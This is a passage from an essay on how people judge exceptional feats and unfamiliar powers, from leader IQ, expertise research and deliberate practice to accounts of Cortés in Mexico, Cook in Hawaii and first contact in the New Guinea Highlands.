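To test the prediction, Antonakis and colleagues studied 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. About eight people rated each manager anonymously, mainly subordinates but also colleagues and the manager's boss. The researchers had complete data, including scores on a 12-minute intelligence test, for 171 managers. They estimated that the people being led had an average IQ of about 106, and added 18 points (1.2 standard deviations of 15 points each) to predict a peak at an IQ of 124.

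As the researchers predicted, ratings rose and then fell for eight of the ten kinds of leadership that people associate with good leaders. The peak averaged about 120, and the difference from 124 was small enough to be chance. The researchers also predicted that ratings of bad leadership would fall and then rise, but those ratings did not show this pattern.

The falling side of the curve is based on data from few people. The managers' scores averaged about 111, with a standard deviation of about 12, so if the scores were normally distributed, only around ten of the 171 managers reached 130.

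More importantly, nobody tested whether the raters could follow their manager's reasoning. They only described how the manager behaved, and a very clever manager might be perfectly clear and still get poor ratings for seeming aloof. A peak near 120 is also compatible with either a narrow limit on understanding or a much wider one. If people could follow someone 32 points above them, twice as far as Simonton assumed, the formula would move the best score for an average group only from 119 to about 122.

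Leaders can receive poor ratings and still perform well. Antonakis and colleagues cite Simonton's earlier work on American presidents, in which estimated intelligence correlated at 0.55 with historians' ratings of performance, although the brightest presidents had won office by the narrowest margins. They also quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb as saying that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand".

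### Naturals and strivers

Observers who recognise an achievement still have to decide what caused it, and their answer can affect how good they think it is. In *Naturals and Strivers*, Chia-Jung Tsay and Mahzarin Banaji (2011) asked professional musicians to assess two pianists with equal achievements. One profile described early signs of innate ability, and the other of motivation and perseverance. The musicians also heard a recording attributed to each pianist, but the same person played in both.

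The musicians said that hard work matters more than talent for success. Yet they rated the "natural" as more talented, more likely to succeed and a better hire. In a further experiment, musicians again preferred the "natural", while people without musical expertise did not.

Preferring the natural can be reasonable, because someone who has reached the same level with less practice may have more room to improve. But this would not explain a difference in how good the playing sounded, and listeners who think they are hearing a gift may be less inclined to ask about the hours of practice behind it. The label also affected the experts more than the novices, even though the experts knew far more about piano playing, which is a reason not to treat expert opinion as neutral on the question of gift or practice.

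### "I could have done that"

A different bias makes feats look more ordinary than they were. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people short accounts of little-known events, such as a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them to estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. He did not tell one group how the event had ended. He told each of the other groups that a different outcome had happened, so most of them received a false ending.

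People thought that whichever ending they heard had been more likely all along. For example, the average probability for a British victory rose from about a third to well over half among readers who believed that the British had won. Knowing the ending also changed which facts in the account seemed relevant. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, they still overestimated what they would have known, and they made the same mistake about other readers. They were largely unaware that the ending had influenced them.

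People say "I could have done that" only after seeing the answer. Kac used this feeling to tell ordinary geniuses from magicians, and hindsight can create it. Once readers have seen the decisive step in a solution, they notice the clues pointing to it and lose sight of the many other things they might have tried. Fischhoff's readers were judging historical events, not their own abilities, so applying his result to feats of skill is an inference. But the two situations are very similar, because in both people have to reconstruct what they would have thought beforehand.

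The remedy is to ask people for their judgments beforehand. Someone who thinks they could have found a solution can try the next problem before seeing its answer, and someone who thinks an outcome was obvious can estimate the probability of the next one. Caplan's public bet on exam-taking AI recorded his expectation in advance, so we needn't rely on his memory of how surprised he was. Most observers of great feats in the past left no forecast, and their later claims that a feat was simple, or that they had expected it, deserve less trust than their accounts of what they tried at the time.

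## Memory feats and champion swimming: what training explained

Listeners who credit a pianist's success to talent or to practice are mostly guessing. For a few feats, researchers have gathered better evidence by testing what the skill depends on or by watching someone acquire it.

### The chess master's glance

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players positions from unfamiliar games for five seconds, then had them reconstruct the positions on an empty board. The positions had about 25 pieces, and grandmasters and masters typically placed 23 or 24 correctly. Weaker players did much worse. De Groot had also compared how players think about a move. Masters considered better moves than weaker players did, but they didn't consider more moves or look noticeably further ahead.

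In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested whether chess masters have extraordinary memories by comparing a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked at a board for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it. Some positions came from real games, while others had the same pieces scattered at random. On real middle-game positions, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. On the random boards the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on the real ones.

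The master placed 16 pieces correctly, well short of the 23 or 24 in de Groot's study, probably because some of the positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. He complained that he couldn't get the sense of such positions. On a second set without this problem, he placed 81% of the pieces correctly.

People can hold only a handful of separate items in mind for a few seconds. Chase and Simon's explanation is that a master's items are bigger, because each is a familiar arrangement of several pieces, which they called a chunk. Where a beginner sees a king, a rook and three pawns, a master sees a castled king and has only that to remember. Five chunks of four or five pieces each make 20 to 25 pieces, which is most of the board. The master recognised four of the nine games in the second set but recalled those positions hardly better than the rest, so remembering particular games doesn't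 explain the feat.

Skill does help slightly on random boards. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players beat the weakest on random boards in every one except Chase and Simon's own. The advantage was about one extra piece for every 400 points of chess rating, roughly the gap between a good club player and a master. On real positions, the same gap was worth about five pieces. Chunking can also explain the advantage on random boards, since someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will sometimes find one there by luck.

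### From seven digits to eighty

Chess masters are already skilled when researchers test them, so nobody can tell how good their memories were to begin with. The psychologists William Chase and K. Anders Ericsson avoided this problem by training a beginner, Steve Faloon. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson describes Faloon as about as typical a Carnegie Mellon undergraduate as they could have hoped to find.

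An experimenter read random digits aloud, one per second, and Faloon repeated them in order. If he was right, the next string was one digit longer, and if he was wrong, one digit shorter. At first he could repeat about seven digits, like most people. After more than 230 hours of practice, he could repeat 79 (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980).

Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, explain how Faloon did it. He was a very good long-distance runner, so when he heard 3, 4, 9, 2, he thought of 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, which he knew as a near-world-record time for the mile. He then had to remember one thing instead of four, and he already knew a lot about it. To recall the digits, he thought of the near-record mile and then its time.

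On his 39th day of practice, Faloon repeated 22 digits, a personal best. He had turned 4131 into a mile in 4:13.1 and 9462 into two miles in 9:46.2. He had no code for 494 or 870, which can't be times because seconds stop at 59, so he just had to remember them. Later he added ages and dates, so that 896 became a very old man of 89.6, and 1943 was "near the end of World War II".

He also had to keep the groups in order. He could do this for only three or four at a time, so he arranged them into clusters of no more than four. A string of 80 digits contains at least 20 groups, so most of his later progress depended on organising groups rather than inventing new codes.

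Faloon's own description could have been wrong, so Chase and Ericsson tested it. When they gave him strings with no running times in them, his average fell from 15.9 digits to 12.7. It would probably have fallen further if he hadn't found workarounds, such as treating 564 as 5:64, a 6:04 mile. When they gave him strings made entirely of running times, his average rose from 15.3 to 19.5. After he had practiced with digits for three months, they tested him on consonants, and he could repeat about six.

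So his short-term memory had not grown. When he repeated 80 digits, he was holding about as many items in mind as anyone else, though a listener might have imagined that his short-term memory was ten times larger than normal.

Nobody predicted this, including Faloon. On the fourth day he explained that he had reached his limit. On the fifth he first used a running time, and his score jumped. The researchers had planned to test him for a couple of weeks, but were still testing him two years later. Yet anyone can check his answers against the list, and can understand the method in a minute or two.

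Understanding a conjuror's method is often enough to repeat the trick, but a listener who knows about Faloon's running times still needs a great deal of practice to repeat 80 digits. Another volunteer did about as well as Faloon for the first four days, never thought of a code, and quit after a couple of weeks.

At least some people can be taught a memory technique instead of having to discover one by luck. In *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* (1987), researchers taught two people to turn digits into historical dates or concrete nouns and to place them along an imagined route. After 86 sessions, one could recall 90 digits read at one per second, though the researchers had chosen digits that fitted the dates this person knew. The other reached 80 after 70 sessions, with five seconds for each digit. Two successes don't show how many people would succeed. Memory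 competitors have since gone much further, and by 2020 the record for spoken digits was 547.

### Swimmers and the case against "talent"

Few people had ever tried to master the odd skill of remembering digits. Competitive swimming is a harder test, because huge numbers of children take it up and many train for years. The sociologist Daniel Chambliss spent about six years observing swimmers at every level, from country club teams to Olympic champions. In *The Mundanity of Excellence* (1989), he concluded that a superlative performance is "a confluence of dozens of small skills or activities", none of them extraordinary, each practised until it is a habit. A swimmer learns to do a proper flip turn, then to push off the wall with her arms squeezed together over her head, then to put her hands into the water without trapping air, and she gets slightly faster each time.

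When the American swimmer Mary T. Meagher was 13, she decided to try for the world record in the 200-metre butterfly and made two changes. She started arriving on time for every practice, and she did every practice turn by competition rules, which most swimmers don't bother to do. She went on to break the record and win three Olympic gold medals. She told Chambliss that "people don't know how ordinary success is."

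The best swimmers are so closely matched that a small advantage can decide a race. Rowdy Gaines won the 100-metre freestyle at the 1984 Olympics by 0.44 seconds, less than 1% of his time. He and his coach had discussed the starter's tendency to fire the gun early. Gaines anticipated the gun and left his block before the others, but a spectator would have seen only that he was faster.

Chambliss argued that swimmers move up a level by doing things differently, and that adding hours, miles or faster strokes doesn't usually get them there. In the breaststroke, for example, the lowest-ranked swimmers pull their arms far back, while the highest-ranked sweep them out to the side and in again. The diver Greg Louganis, who won two gold medals in 1984, trained for only three hours a day but tried to make every dive perfect. Faloon also improved by changing what he did with the digits. The name "skill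 at scale" is therefore slightly misleading if it suggests a greater amount of one ability, because both cases involved many ordinary abilities, including some that an onlooker wouldn't think of as relevant.

Chambliss also objected to "talent" as an explanation. People who watch a finished performance cannot see the separate habits in it, so they attribute the whole to a gift. In his view, this is at best an easy way of admitting that we don't know the answer. He has a point, since people who say that Meagher won because she was talented have usually inferred the talent from the winning.

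Chambliss's alternative explanation still includes much of what people call talent. The factors he thinks explain success better include height, coordination, inherited muscle structure and the proportion of fast-twitch muscle fibre, which are most of what people mean by natural ability in a swimmer. He doesn't deny that such ability exists, and claims only that excellence requires less of it than people believe. His fieldwork can't settle how much less. He compared swimmers who reached different levels, which can show what champions do, but nobody assigned ordinary swimmers to do the same things and counted how many became champions.

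### How much of the difference is practice?

In 1993 Ericsson and two colleagues made the stronger claim that differences in what they called deliberate practice could largely account for differences in performance, with no need for scarce innate talent. They based this on a study of violinists at a music academy. By the age of 20, the best had practised alone for more than 10,000 hours on average, compared with about 7,800 for good violinists and 4,600 for the least accomplished group. The writer Malcolm Gladwell later popularised this as the "10,000-hour rule". Ericsson rejected the rule because his research had found no such threshold, and he estimated that winning an international piano competition takes about 25,000 hours.

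The most serious evidence against the claim comes from a 2014 meta-analysis. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald) combined 88 studies of 11,135 people and found an average correlation of 0.35 between accumulated practice and performance. Squaring that correlation gives the share of the variance in performance that practice explains, which is about 12%. Among people who had all practised for the same time, the variance in performance would therefore still be about 88% of what it is among everyone.

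The researchers published a correction in 2018, and Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, give the revised figures.

| Field | Variance explained by practice, as first published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 12% | 14% |

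The amount of practice individuals need varies just as widely. In one study of chess players in Buenos Aires, one player became a master after 3,016 hours of practice, while another needed 23,608.

Ericsson replied that most of the practice counted in the meta-analysis was not deliberate practice. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, say that the term originally meant practice that a qualified teacher designs for one student, with a clear goal, immediate feedback and repeated attempts. The meta-analysis had included nursing students' hours in lectures, team training, and athletes' time watching their sport on television. When Ericsson and Harwell kept only studies of solitary, purposeful practice with a sound measure of performance, practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after they corrected for measurement error.

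Researchers make that correction because people can't remember exactly how much they practised 15 years ago, and such errors make the correlation look weaker than it is. They divide the explained share by the reliability of each measure, where 1 means no error. Ericsson and Harwell assumed a reliability of 0.6 for practice, and their result implies about 0.8 for performance, since 0.29 ÷ (0.6 × 0.8) is about 0.6, or 60%. In an earlier analysis of chess and music, Hambrick and colleagues had assumed 0.8 for practice. With that figure, the same 29% would become only about 45%. A guess about how well people remember their past practice can therefore determine whether practice appears to explain most of the difference between people or less than half of it.

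Ericsson's narrower definition is reasonable for describing the best way to train, but he did not always keep to it. Hambrick and colleagues point out that he once rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some of his own that he had earlier cited as evidence for deliberate practice. Even the 61% would not all be an effect of practice. People tend to give up things they are bad at, so those who have practised most may include many who found the activity easy from the start.

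Hambrick and colleagues report that hours of practice explained only 1% of the variance in performance among elite athletes, partly because athletes at that level differ so little. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) found that world-class performers had progressed more slowly in their early years than those just below them, and had practised a wider range of disciplines. This challenges both the view that performance depends simply on hours in one discipline and the judgment of the musicians who preferred a "natural" with early signs of ability.

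Faloon's tenfold gain in the digit experiment shows how much one person can improve with training, while the meta-analysis is about why people differ from each other. The two findings are consistent because people could all improve enormously and still differ widely.

For the same reason, breaking a feat into ordinary parts does not show that anyone could perform it. Suppose a champion's swimming consists of 30 habits, and nine in ten swimmers could learn each one. If the chances are independent, only about 4% of swimmers (0.9³⁰) could learn all 30. The figure would probably be higher, because someone who learns one habit easily is likely to learn others easily too. But they would also need a suitable body, a good coach, a pool nearby and the desire to train for years.

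## Mexico in 1519 and Hawaii in 1779: were Europeans taken for gods?

A swimmer who loses to Meagher knows what a turn is and can watch how she does one. But when two peoples meet for the first time, one may have ships, animals and weapons that the other has never heard of. The best-known accounts of such meetings come from Mexico, where Hernán Cortés landed in 1519, and Hawaii, where Captain James Cook died in 1779. In these accounts, local people take a European for a returning god.

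People who retell these stories often treat three claims as one: that locals called the Europeans by a divine name, that they believed the Europeans were supernatural, and that they could neither understand nor resist them. Each can be true without the next. For example, someone who sincerely believes that a visitor is a god may still work out how to kill his horse.

### Dating the Quetzalcoatl story

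The historian Camilla Townsend argues in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that there is little evidence that anyone in Mexico seriously believed Cortés was the god Quetzalcoatl, and no meaningful evidence that a story about Quetzalcoatl's return existed before the conquest. In the familiar story she disputes, the god had disappeared into the east, promising to return on a certain date, and Cortés happened to land that year. Moctezuma, the Aztec ruler, then supposedly took him for the god and gave up his throne.

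Much of her case depends on the dates of the written sources. Cortés described his meeting with Moctezuma during the war, in the *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*. Francisco López de Gómara, later his chaplain, wrote his biography. The Franciscan friar Motolinía wrote a history, and Nahuas, the speakers of the Aztecs' language, Nahuatl, wrote the Annals of Tlatelolco. Another Franciscan, Bernardino de Sahagún, compiled the Florentine Codex, an encyclopedia of Aztec life, with Nahua assistants. Its Book Twelve covers the conquest and draws on interviews with elders. World History Commons' *The Florentine Codex* dates those interviews to about 1553–55.

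| Text | Date | On the Spaniards as gods |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés's second letter | October 1520 | Moctezuma expects the descendants of a departed prince |
| Motolinía's history | early 1540s | People think their god is arriving, then decide there are many gods |
| Annals of Tlatelolco | probably mid-1540s | Calls the Spaniards *teotl*, often translated "god", but doesn't connect Cortés with Quetzalcoatl |
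| López de Gómara's biography | 1552 | Onlookers exclaim, "These men are gods!" |
| Florentine Codex, Book Twelve | 1550s and 1560s | Moctezuma believes that Quetzalcoatl has landed |

López de Gómara had never been to the Americas. Cortés was there and was writing to impress a king, but he never reported that anyone took him for a god. In the passage reproduced in the American Historical Association's *Cortes on Meeting Moctezuma*, Moctezuma tells him that a prince once led the Aztecs' ancestors to Mexico and left when they would no longer obey him, and that the prince's descendants would one day come to conquer the land.

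The historian Susan Gillespie traced Quetzalcoatl through every sixteenth-century text that mentions him. He was certainly an old god, a feathered serpent who moved between earth and sky. But in the earliest texts the exile is a mortal, usually called Huemac or Topiltzin. Spanish texts began to call the exile Quetzalcoatl in the 1540s, and all the parts of the story first appear together in Sahagún's Codex.

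Some details also fit the story badly. Quetzalcoatl was not especially important in Tenochtitlan, but he was in Cholula, which by Townsend's account was the only city to mount a concerted attack on Cortés as he marched inland. The coincidence of dates fails too, because in the Codex, Moctezuma's stewards had already taken the explorer Juan de Grijalva for Quetzalcoatl in 1518.

The Codex's Nahuatl text differs from Sahagún's Spanish version beside it. The historian James Lockhart translated both in *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 02*. In the Nahuatl, the stewards make an "earth-eating gesture" at the prow of their boat and think that Quetzalcoatl Topiltzin has come. In the Spanish, they kiss the prows "as a sign of worship" and think he is "the god Quetzalcoatl". Later in the Nahuatl, however, the stewards tell Moctezuma that they have seen "our lords the gods". But they had approached the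 ships pretending to be traders, in order to spy on them.

Townsend suggests why Nahua writers might have adopted the story. Sahagún's assistants were sons and grandsons of the city's nobles and priests, whom others could blame for failing to foresee the invasion. A prophecy would have meant that these families had known it was coming. The omens in Book Twelve also closely match passages in Greek and Latin books that the assistants could have read. Hindsight bias probably made the story easier to believe, since the assistants had known the outcome for thirty years and had their families' reputations to protect.

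The Spaniards also had a motive for telling this story. Charles V could lawfully annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, so Cortés needed to claim that Moctezuma had submitted and that his people had then rebelled. Anna Della Subin, who has written a book about men mistaken for gods, made a similar point in Mexico News Daily's *Did the Mexica consider Hernán Cortés a god?*, that the conquest would look like a handover if Moctezuma thought the rightful owner of his land had arrived.

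In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) and *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), Matthew Restall argues that Moctezuma neither surrendered to Cortés nor took him for a god. Courtly Nahuatl was so indirect that a speaker might say the opposite of what he meant. In Lockhart's translation of *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 16*, Moctezuma tells Cortés that he has only been keeping the "seat of authority" for him, which may have been the good manners of a great king. The speech does not mention Quetzalcoatl. In the later book, Restall suggests that Moctezuma, who kept a famous zoo, let the Spaniards in partly because he was a collector and wanted to study them.

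Historians who keep part of the older account can cite the same speech. Cortés's letter of 1520 already includes an absent ruler with a claim to the throne, years before the friars could have taught anyone the story. H. B. Nicholson, who studied the legends of Quetzalcoatl for decades, thought the belief in Quetzalcoatl's return was probably older than the conquest. Townsend herself accepts that Moctezuma may have said something like what Cortés reported, apart from the surrender. The historian of religion Davíd Carrasco, reviewing a later book of hers, stresses that gods were part of daily life for the Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan. A religious explanation of the strangers would have come more easily to them than to us.

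This is a good reply to the claim that friars invented everything, but it doesn't support the familiar story that the Spaniards were taken for gods, because the heir of a departed prince is not a god. Even a sincere belief in the heir's claim would not have helped Moctezuma understand how a cannon worked.

### What *teotl* meant

The best evidence that Nahuas thought the Spaniards were gods is the word *teotl*, which the Spaniards heard as *teul* and translated as "god". Several conquistadors insisted that people had called them this, and Sahagún's assistants believed that their own parents had done so. Townsend agrees that it happened but disputes what the word meant.

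People in Mexico normally identified a person by town or by role, such as prince or tribute collector. The Spaniards had no known town or role, so people called them "teotl". The word could mean a god, but also an unpredictable power, or a human being who played a god in a ceremony and was sometimes sacrificed afterward. Bernal Díaz, a soldier under Cortés, first translated it as "god" or "demon". It soon became little more than a name, since the Spaniards were using it to introduce themselves. After the war the Nahuas learned to call them Christians, and Motolinía noted with scorn that some Spaniards complained about the change.

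Díaz also has Moctezuma apply the word to himself. In the passage in Macmillan's *The Meeting of Cortés and Moctezuma*, he laughs at his enemies for telling Cortés that he is "a sort of God or Teul" with houses made of gold. He shows that he is flesh and bone, and says Cortés must have taken such tales as a joke, just as he took the tales of the Spaniards' "thunder and lightning". Díaz wrote decades later and borrowed heavily from López de Gómara, so these may not be Moctezuma's words. But if people could call a neighbouring king a *teul*, their use of the word doesn't show that they found someone incomprehensible.

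The Spaniards tried to take advantage of the word *teul*. Some towns near the coast wanted help against Aztec troops, and Cortés sent them one old musketeer, Heredia, who was lame, scarred and blind in one eye. Heredia walked through the forest firing into the air, and the chiefs told other towns that they were bringing a *teul* to kill the Aztecs. Townsend concludes that these people saw the Spaniards as bizarre sorcerers whose powers they might turn against their overlords.

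That is still a supernatural belief. Townsend's evidence is much stronger against the idea that people worshipped the Spaniards than against the idea that they credited them with magic. Moctezuma is also supposed to have sent medicine men against the Spaniards. Townsend argues that this makes no sense if he thought the Spaniards were gods, because sorcerers fought human enemies. But sending medicine men would make good sense if he took the Spaniards for sorcerers.

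Translation could make a plain description sound like astonishment. In one Spanish history, a messenger tells Moctezuma that he has seen a hill or a house moving on the sea. In Nahuatl, the word for "settlement" is literally "water-hill" and the word for "boat" is "water-house". Townsend suspects that the messenger said he had seen a boat, and that someone left out "water".

### What the Mexica did about horses, guns and ships

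Writers on both sides described the war, so people's actions are easier to establish than their beliefs. Moctezuma had the coast watched after the first sighting of a Spanish ship in 1517. When Cortés landed, Moctezuma sent painters to record the numbers of men, boats and "deer", as Nahuas called the horses. Motolinía wrote that people in the first villages thought a horse and its rider were one creature, but discovered their mistake within days.

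The second half of Book Twelve has the fullest Nahua account of the fighting. Townsend trusts it much more than the first half, which describes omens and Moctezuma's anguish. Her reason is that the old men Sahagún's assistants interviewed could have fought in the war when they were young, whereas Moctezuma's closest advisers had died in it. After thirty years among Spaniards, though, the old men may have remembered the guns as less strange than they had seemed at the time.

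In 1521 the Spaniards besieged Tenochtitlan by land and water. Once the Mexica could "see and judge how the guns hit", as Lockhart translates it in *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 30*, they stopped advancing in straight lines and zigzagged. When a cannon was about to fire, they threw themselves to the ground. They made extra-long spears against horsemen. They also lured two Spanish boats into shallow water and captured them, and opened a dike to try to trap the Spaniards on an island.

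The Mexica used captured weapons where they could. In Lockhart's translation of *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 31*, a horseman runs his lance through a warrior, who seizes it. Other warriors then wrench it away, unhorse the Spaniard and kill him. The Mexica apparently made some captured crossbowmen either shoot at their own side or give lessons, but the arrows went astray. When the Spaniards fled and left a cannon behind, the warriors had neither the ammunition nor the training to fire it. They pushed it into the water, which kept the Spaniards from getting it back.

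The Mexica therefore quickly passed part of the test of comprehension. They learned what a gun did and how to avoid being hit. Unlike the 10th-century householder with the air conditioner, they needed no convincing that the device worked, because they had seen cannon knock down their walls. But they could not make gunpowder, and seeing cannon work did not bring them much closer to having their own.

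The Nahua defenders could also recognise a failure. The Spaniards built a catapult to bombard the crowded quarter where they had taken refuge. Cortés wrote that the sight of it caused such terror that he thought the enemy might surrender. The Nahua version, in Lockhart's translation of *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 38*, is close to comedy. The stone lands behind the marketplace, and the Spaniards argue, jabbing their fingers at one another. The onlookers examine the machine, see that it has a sling on the end, and name it the "wooden sling". Later in the chapter, warriors call their enemies "little barbarians".

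The Nahua writers gave material causes for their losses. The Annals of Tlatelolco report that the war leaders "were dying from the guns and iron bolts", and Townsend finds the Nahuatl word for metal or iron throughout Book Twelve.

Within four years of the first sighting of a Spanish ship, people in Mexico had also learned to help build European ships. Cortés needed 13 brigantines to attack a city in a lake. *Masters of the Land*, a recent study of the project, shows that his Native allies did much of the work, felling timber, carving and carrying it, and digging a canal.

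The city fell despite all this. The Mexica had driven the Spaniards out in the summer of 1520, killing 400 to 600 of them and at least a thousand of their allies from Tlaxcala. But seven ships arrived in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521, and by that spring Cortés had 86 horsemen, 118 men with crossbows or guns, about 700 foot soldiers, 18 cannon and thousands of allies.

Townsend thinks the Spaniards, or some later expedition, were bound to win because of their technology, which she says includes ships and printing presses. Restall gives more weight to Native allies and disease, along with steel swords. Townsend replies that smallpox struck the allies too, and that towns joined Cortés largely because they had seen what he did to those that refused. Cortés boasted of burning more than ten villages before the Tlaxcalans made peace.

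Either way, the Spaniards did not need to be cleverer than the Mexica. Townsend follows the biologist Jared Diamond in tracing the Spaniards' technology to a long head start in farming, which depended on the wild plants available. The Spaniards had also accumulated information, while Moctezuma's sages searched their records for anything about the strangers and found nothing. In the same year that the Mexica drove the Spaniards out, the German artist Albrecht Dürer admired Aztec treasures on show in Brussels.

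Moctezuma seems to have judged the balance of power well. He didn't meet the Spaniards in battle outside his capital, and Townsend argues that he knew he couldn't win quickly on open ground and that his subject cities would rebel if he failed. Later, as a prisoner, he told his warriors, "we are not their match". The quotation comes from Book Twelve, whose writers may have reworded it in hindsight. If he did say it, he foresaw the result, as Deep Blue's opponent did.

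### Cook and the festival of Lono

Several of Cook's officers kept journals, so the evidence from Hawaii begins on the spot. Scholars argue mainly about what the Hawaiians' behaviour meant.

Lono was an *akua*, a word usually translated as "god". WorldDisk's *Sahlins–Obeyesekere debate* lists fertility, agriculture, rainfall, music and peace among his associations. Each winter, after the Pleiades star cluster reappeared in the evening sky, Hawaiians celebrated his return in the Makahiki, a festival lasting about four months. War stopped, and priests carried Lono's image around the island to collect offerings. The image was a tall pole with a crosspiece, from which white cloth hung rather like a sail. At the end of the festival, the king faced a ritual battle with Lono's party, and the priests took the image apart until the next year.

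Cook's ships arrived off the islands in November 1778. They sailed slowly around the island of Hawaii, in the same direction as Lono's procession, and anchored at Kealakekua Bay in January. Huge crowds greeted them with singing and canoes full of pigs and breadfruit (Axis Mundi, *Dying like a god*, 2019). Priests led Cook to the temple of Hikiau, wrapped him in red cloth and called him Lono.

Cook left in early February, around the end of the festival, but a storm damaged a mast and he had to return. This time the Hawaiians received him coolly. After Hawaiians took one of his boats, Cook went ashore with armed marines to take the king, Kalani‘ōpu‘u, hostage. A crowd gathered, fighting broke out, and on 14 February the Hawaiians killed Cook and four of the marines.

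The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that the Hawaiians received Cook as a form of Lono, and that this helps to explain both the welcome and the killing. Cook had arrived and left when Lono should, but his return was out of phase with the calendar, as the Times Higher Education review of the dispute puts it, and in Sahlins's view it made him a threat to the king. Sahlins did not think anyone planned the killing, but he called it the Makahiki "in an historical form", in a passage quoted in the anthropologist Robert Borofsky's survey of the debate.

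Sahlins relied on the match with the calendar, the ceremony at Hikiau and the officers' journals. One journal records that Hawaiians who brought back part of Cook's body asked when Lono would return. He also used the works of 19th-century Hawaiian historians, especially David Malo and Samuel Kamakau. Danish critics objected that Malo and his colleagues had rationalised events long afterwards, and that the earliest voyagers' accounts did not support these historians' descriptions of the festival. In *Captain Cook at Hawaii*, Sahlins (1989) denied that he had accepted the historians uncritically. The critics' objection resembles the one to Book Twelve, but it is less damaging because British journals from the time record the name Lono.

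Gananath Obeyesekere, an anthropologist from Sri Lanka, made the fullest attack on Sahlins in *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992). According to a reviewer in the *Pacific Studies* Book Review Forum, he mainly argues that the Hawaiians named Cook after Lono but did not identify him with the god. On this view, the ceremony at Hikiau made Cook a high-ranking chief. The priests had him bow to the image of another god, which is odd if they thought he was a god himself. Kalani‘ōpu‘u was at war with the neighbouring island of Maui and had good reason to want a well-armed ally. Obeyesekere thought that Europeans had invented the deified Cook and that missionaries had taught the story to the Hawaiian historians.

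He argued that Hawaiians shared a "practical rationality" with everyone else, and would have noticed that a man who spoke no Hawaiian and knew none of their customs was not Lono. Sahlins answered in *How "Natives" Think* (1995). According to the Kirkus review of the book, he found it ludicrous to assume that such common sense would have ruled out the identification. What people count as a god or as a sign of one depends on their culture. An *akua* could appear in many forms, and the highest chiefs also had a divine status. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in "Aloha, aloha" in the *London Review of Books*, warned that choosing between the two sides is not as simple as it looks.

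Most scholars accepted the identification with Lono before Obeyesekere wrote, and his book did not reverse the general view. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz reviewed both books in 1995 and found Sahlins more persuasive. Perkins, a critic interviewed by the newsletter Happy Dancing, thinks Obeyesekere was too quick to dismiss Malo, and especially Kamakau, as products of missionary teaching. He also complains that no Hawaiians took part in a debate about what Hawaiians thought, which is nearly right, though the Hawaiian historian Lilikalā Kame‘eleihiwa did review Obeyesekere in *Book Review Forum*. She wrote that "the best part about Cook's visit is that we killed him", and that most Hawaiians find Cook uninteresting.

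Both sides agree that the Hawaiians called Cook Lono. They disagree about whether the name meant the Hawaiians thought he was a supernatural being, and the journals support Sahlins's view but don't prove it. Neither side thinks that the Hawaiians found Cook incomprehensible. If Sahlins is right, they readily understood him as a figure who came every winter and whose role everyone knew.

The Hawaiians also found that they could resist Cook. In the last fight he fired small shot at a man wearing a thick mat as armour, and the mat stopped it. Hawaiians had valued iron from the start and had been trading food for it, and one of the weapons that killed Cook was an iron dagger from his own ships.

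## New Guinea: first meetings with Europeans and the cargo movements

Historians have to infer what Hawaiians thought of Cook from British journals and Hawaiian books of the following century. A comparable meeting took place in the New Guinea Highlands in the 1930s, recently enough for people on both sides to describe it to film-makers.

Europeans had settled on the island's north coast from 1871, but most believed that nobody lived in the mountains of the interior. Michael Leahy, an Australian who came to New Guinea in 1926 to look for gold, helped to prove this wrong. According to Pacific Wrecks, a history website, he walked across the island with Michael Dwyer in 1930, and in 1933 he and his brother Danny led an expedition that opened up the Wahgi valley in the Western Highlands. About a million people lived in the Highlands. They used stone axes and thought they were the only people in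 the world.

### Film, diaries and witnesses on both sides

Leahy kept diaries and carried a film camera. About fifty years later, his son Richard gave the film-maker Robin Anderson seven rusty cans containing two hours of the footage (Australian Screen, *First Contact*). Anderson and Bob Connolly built their documentary *First Contact* (1983) around it, and interviewed the two surviving Leahy brothers and some of the Highlanders who had seen them arrive. According to Yee's (1993) review of *First Contact*, their 1987 book of the same name also draws on the diaries, photographs and interviews with the prospectors' carriers, who came from the coast.

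The film shows Highlanders seeing an aeroplane, a gramophone and a tin can for the first time, and watching the prospectors shoot a pig to show what a gun could do. Our only evidence of what they were thinking comes from the interviews. By then the witnesses had had half a century to learn who the strangers were, longer than the elders consulted for the Florentine Codex had. They told these stories with some amusement, and may have made their first ideas sound sillier than they were.

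### Were the strangers spirits?

The anthology *Points Unknown* (Roberts, 2000) reprints part of Connolly and Anderson's account. Highlanders believed in a world of spirits, so they readily thought they recognised particular people among the strangers, such as their own fathers, brothers or sons. Some called the visitors "men from heaven" and thought their lanterns were the moon or a piece of it. Others had no theory, and one Highlander, quoted in O'Reilly's *The Last First Contact*, remembered wondering whether the white man had come from the ground, the sky or the water.

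Connolly and Anderson think that the belief in spirits helped people come to terms quickly with an event nothing had prepared them for. That seems right, because the spirit of a dead brother was much more familiar to them than an Australian gold prospector, and they already had some idea of how to behave towards a spirit.

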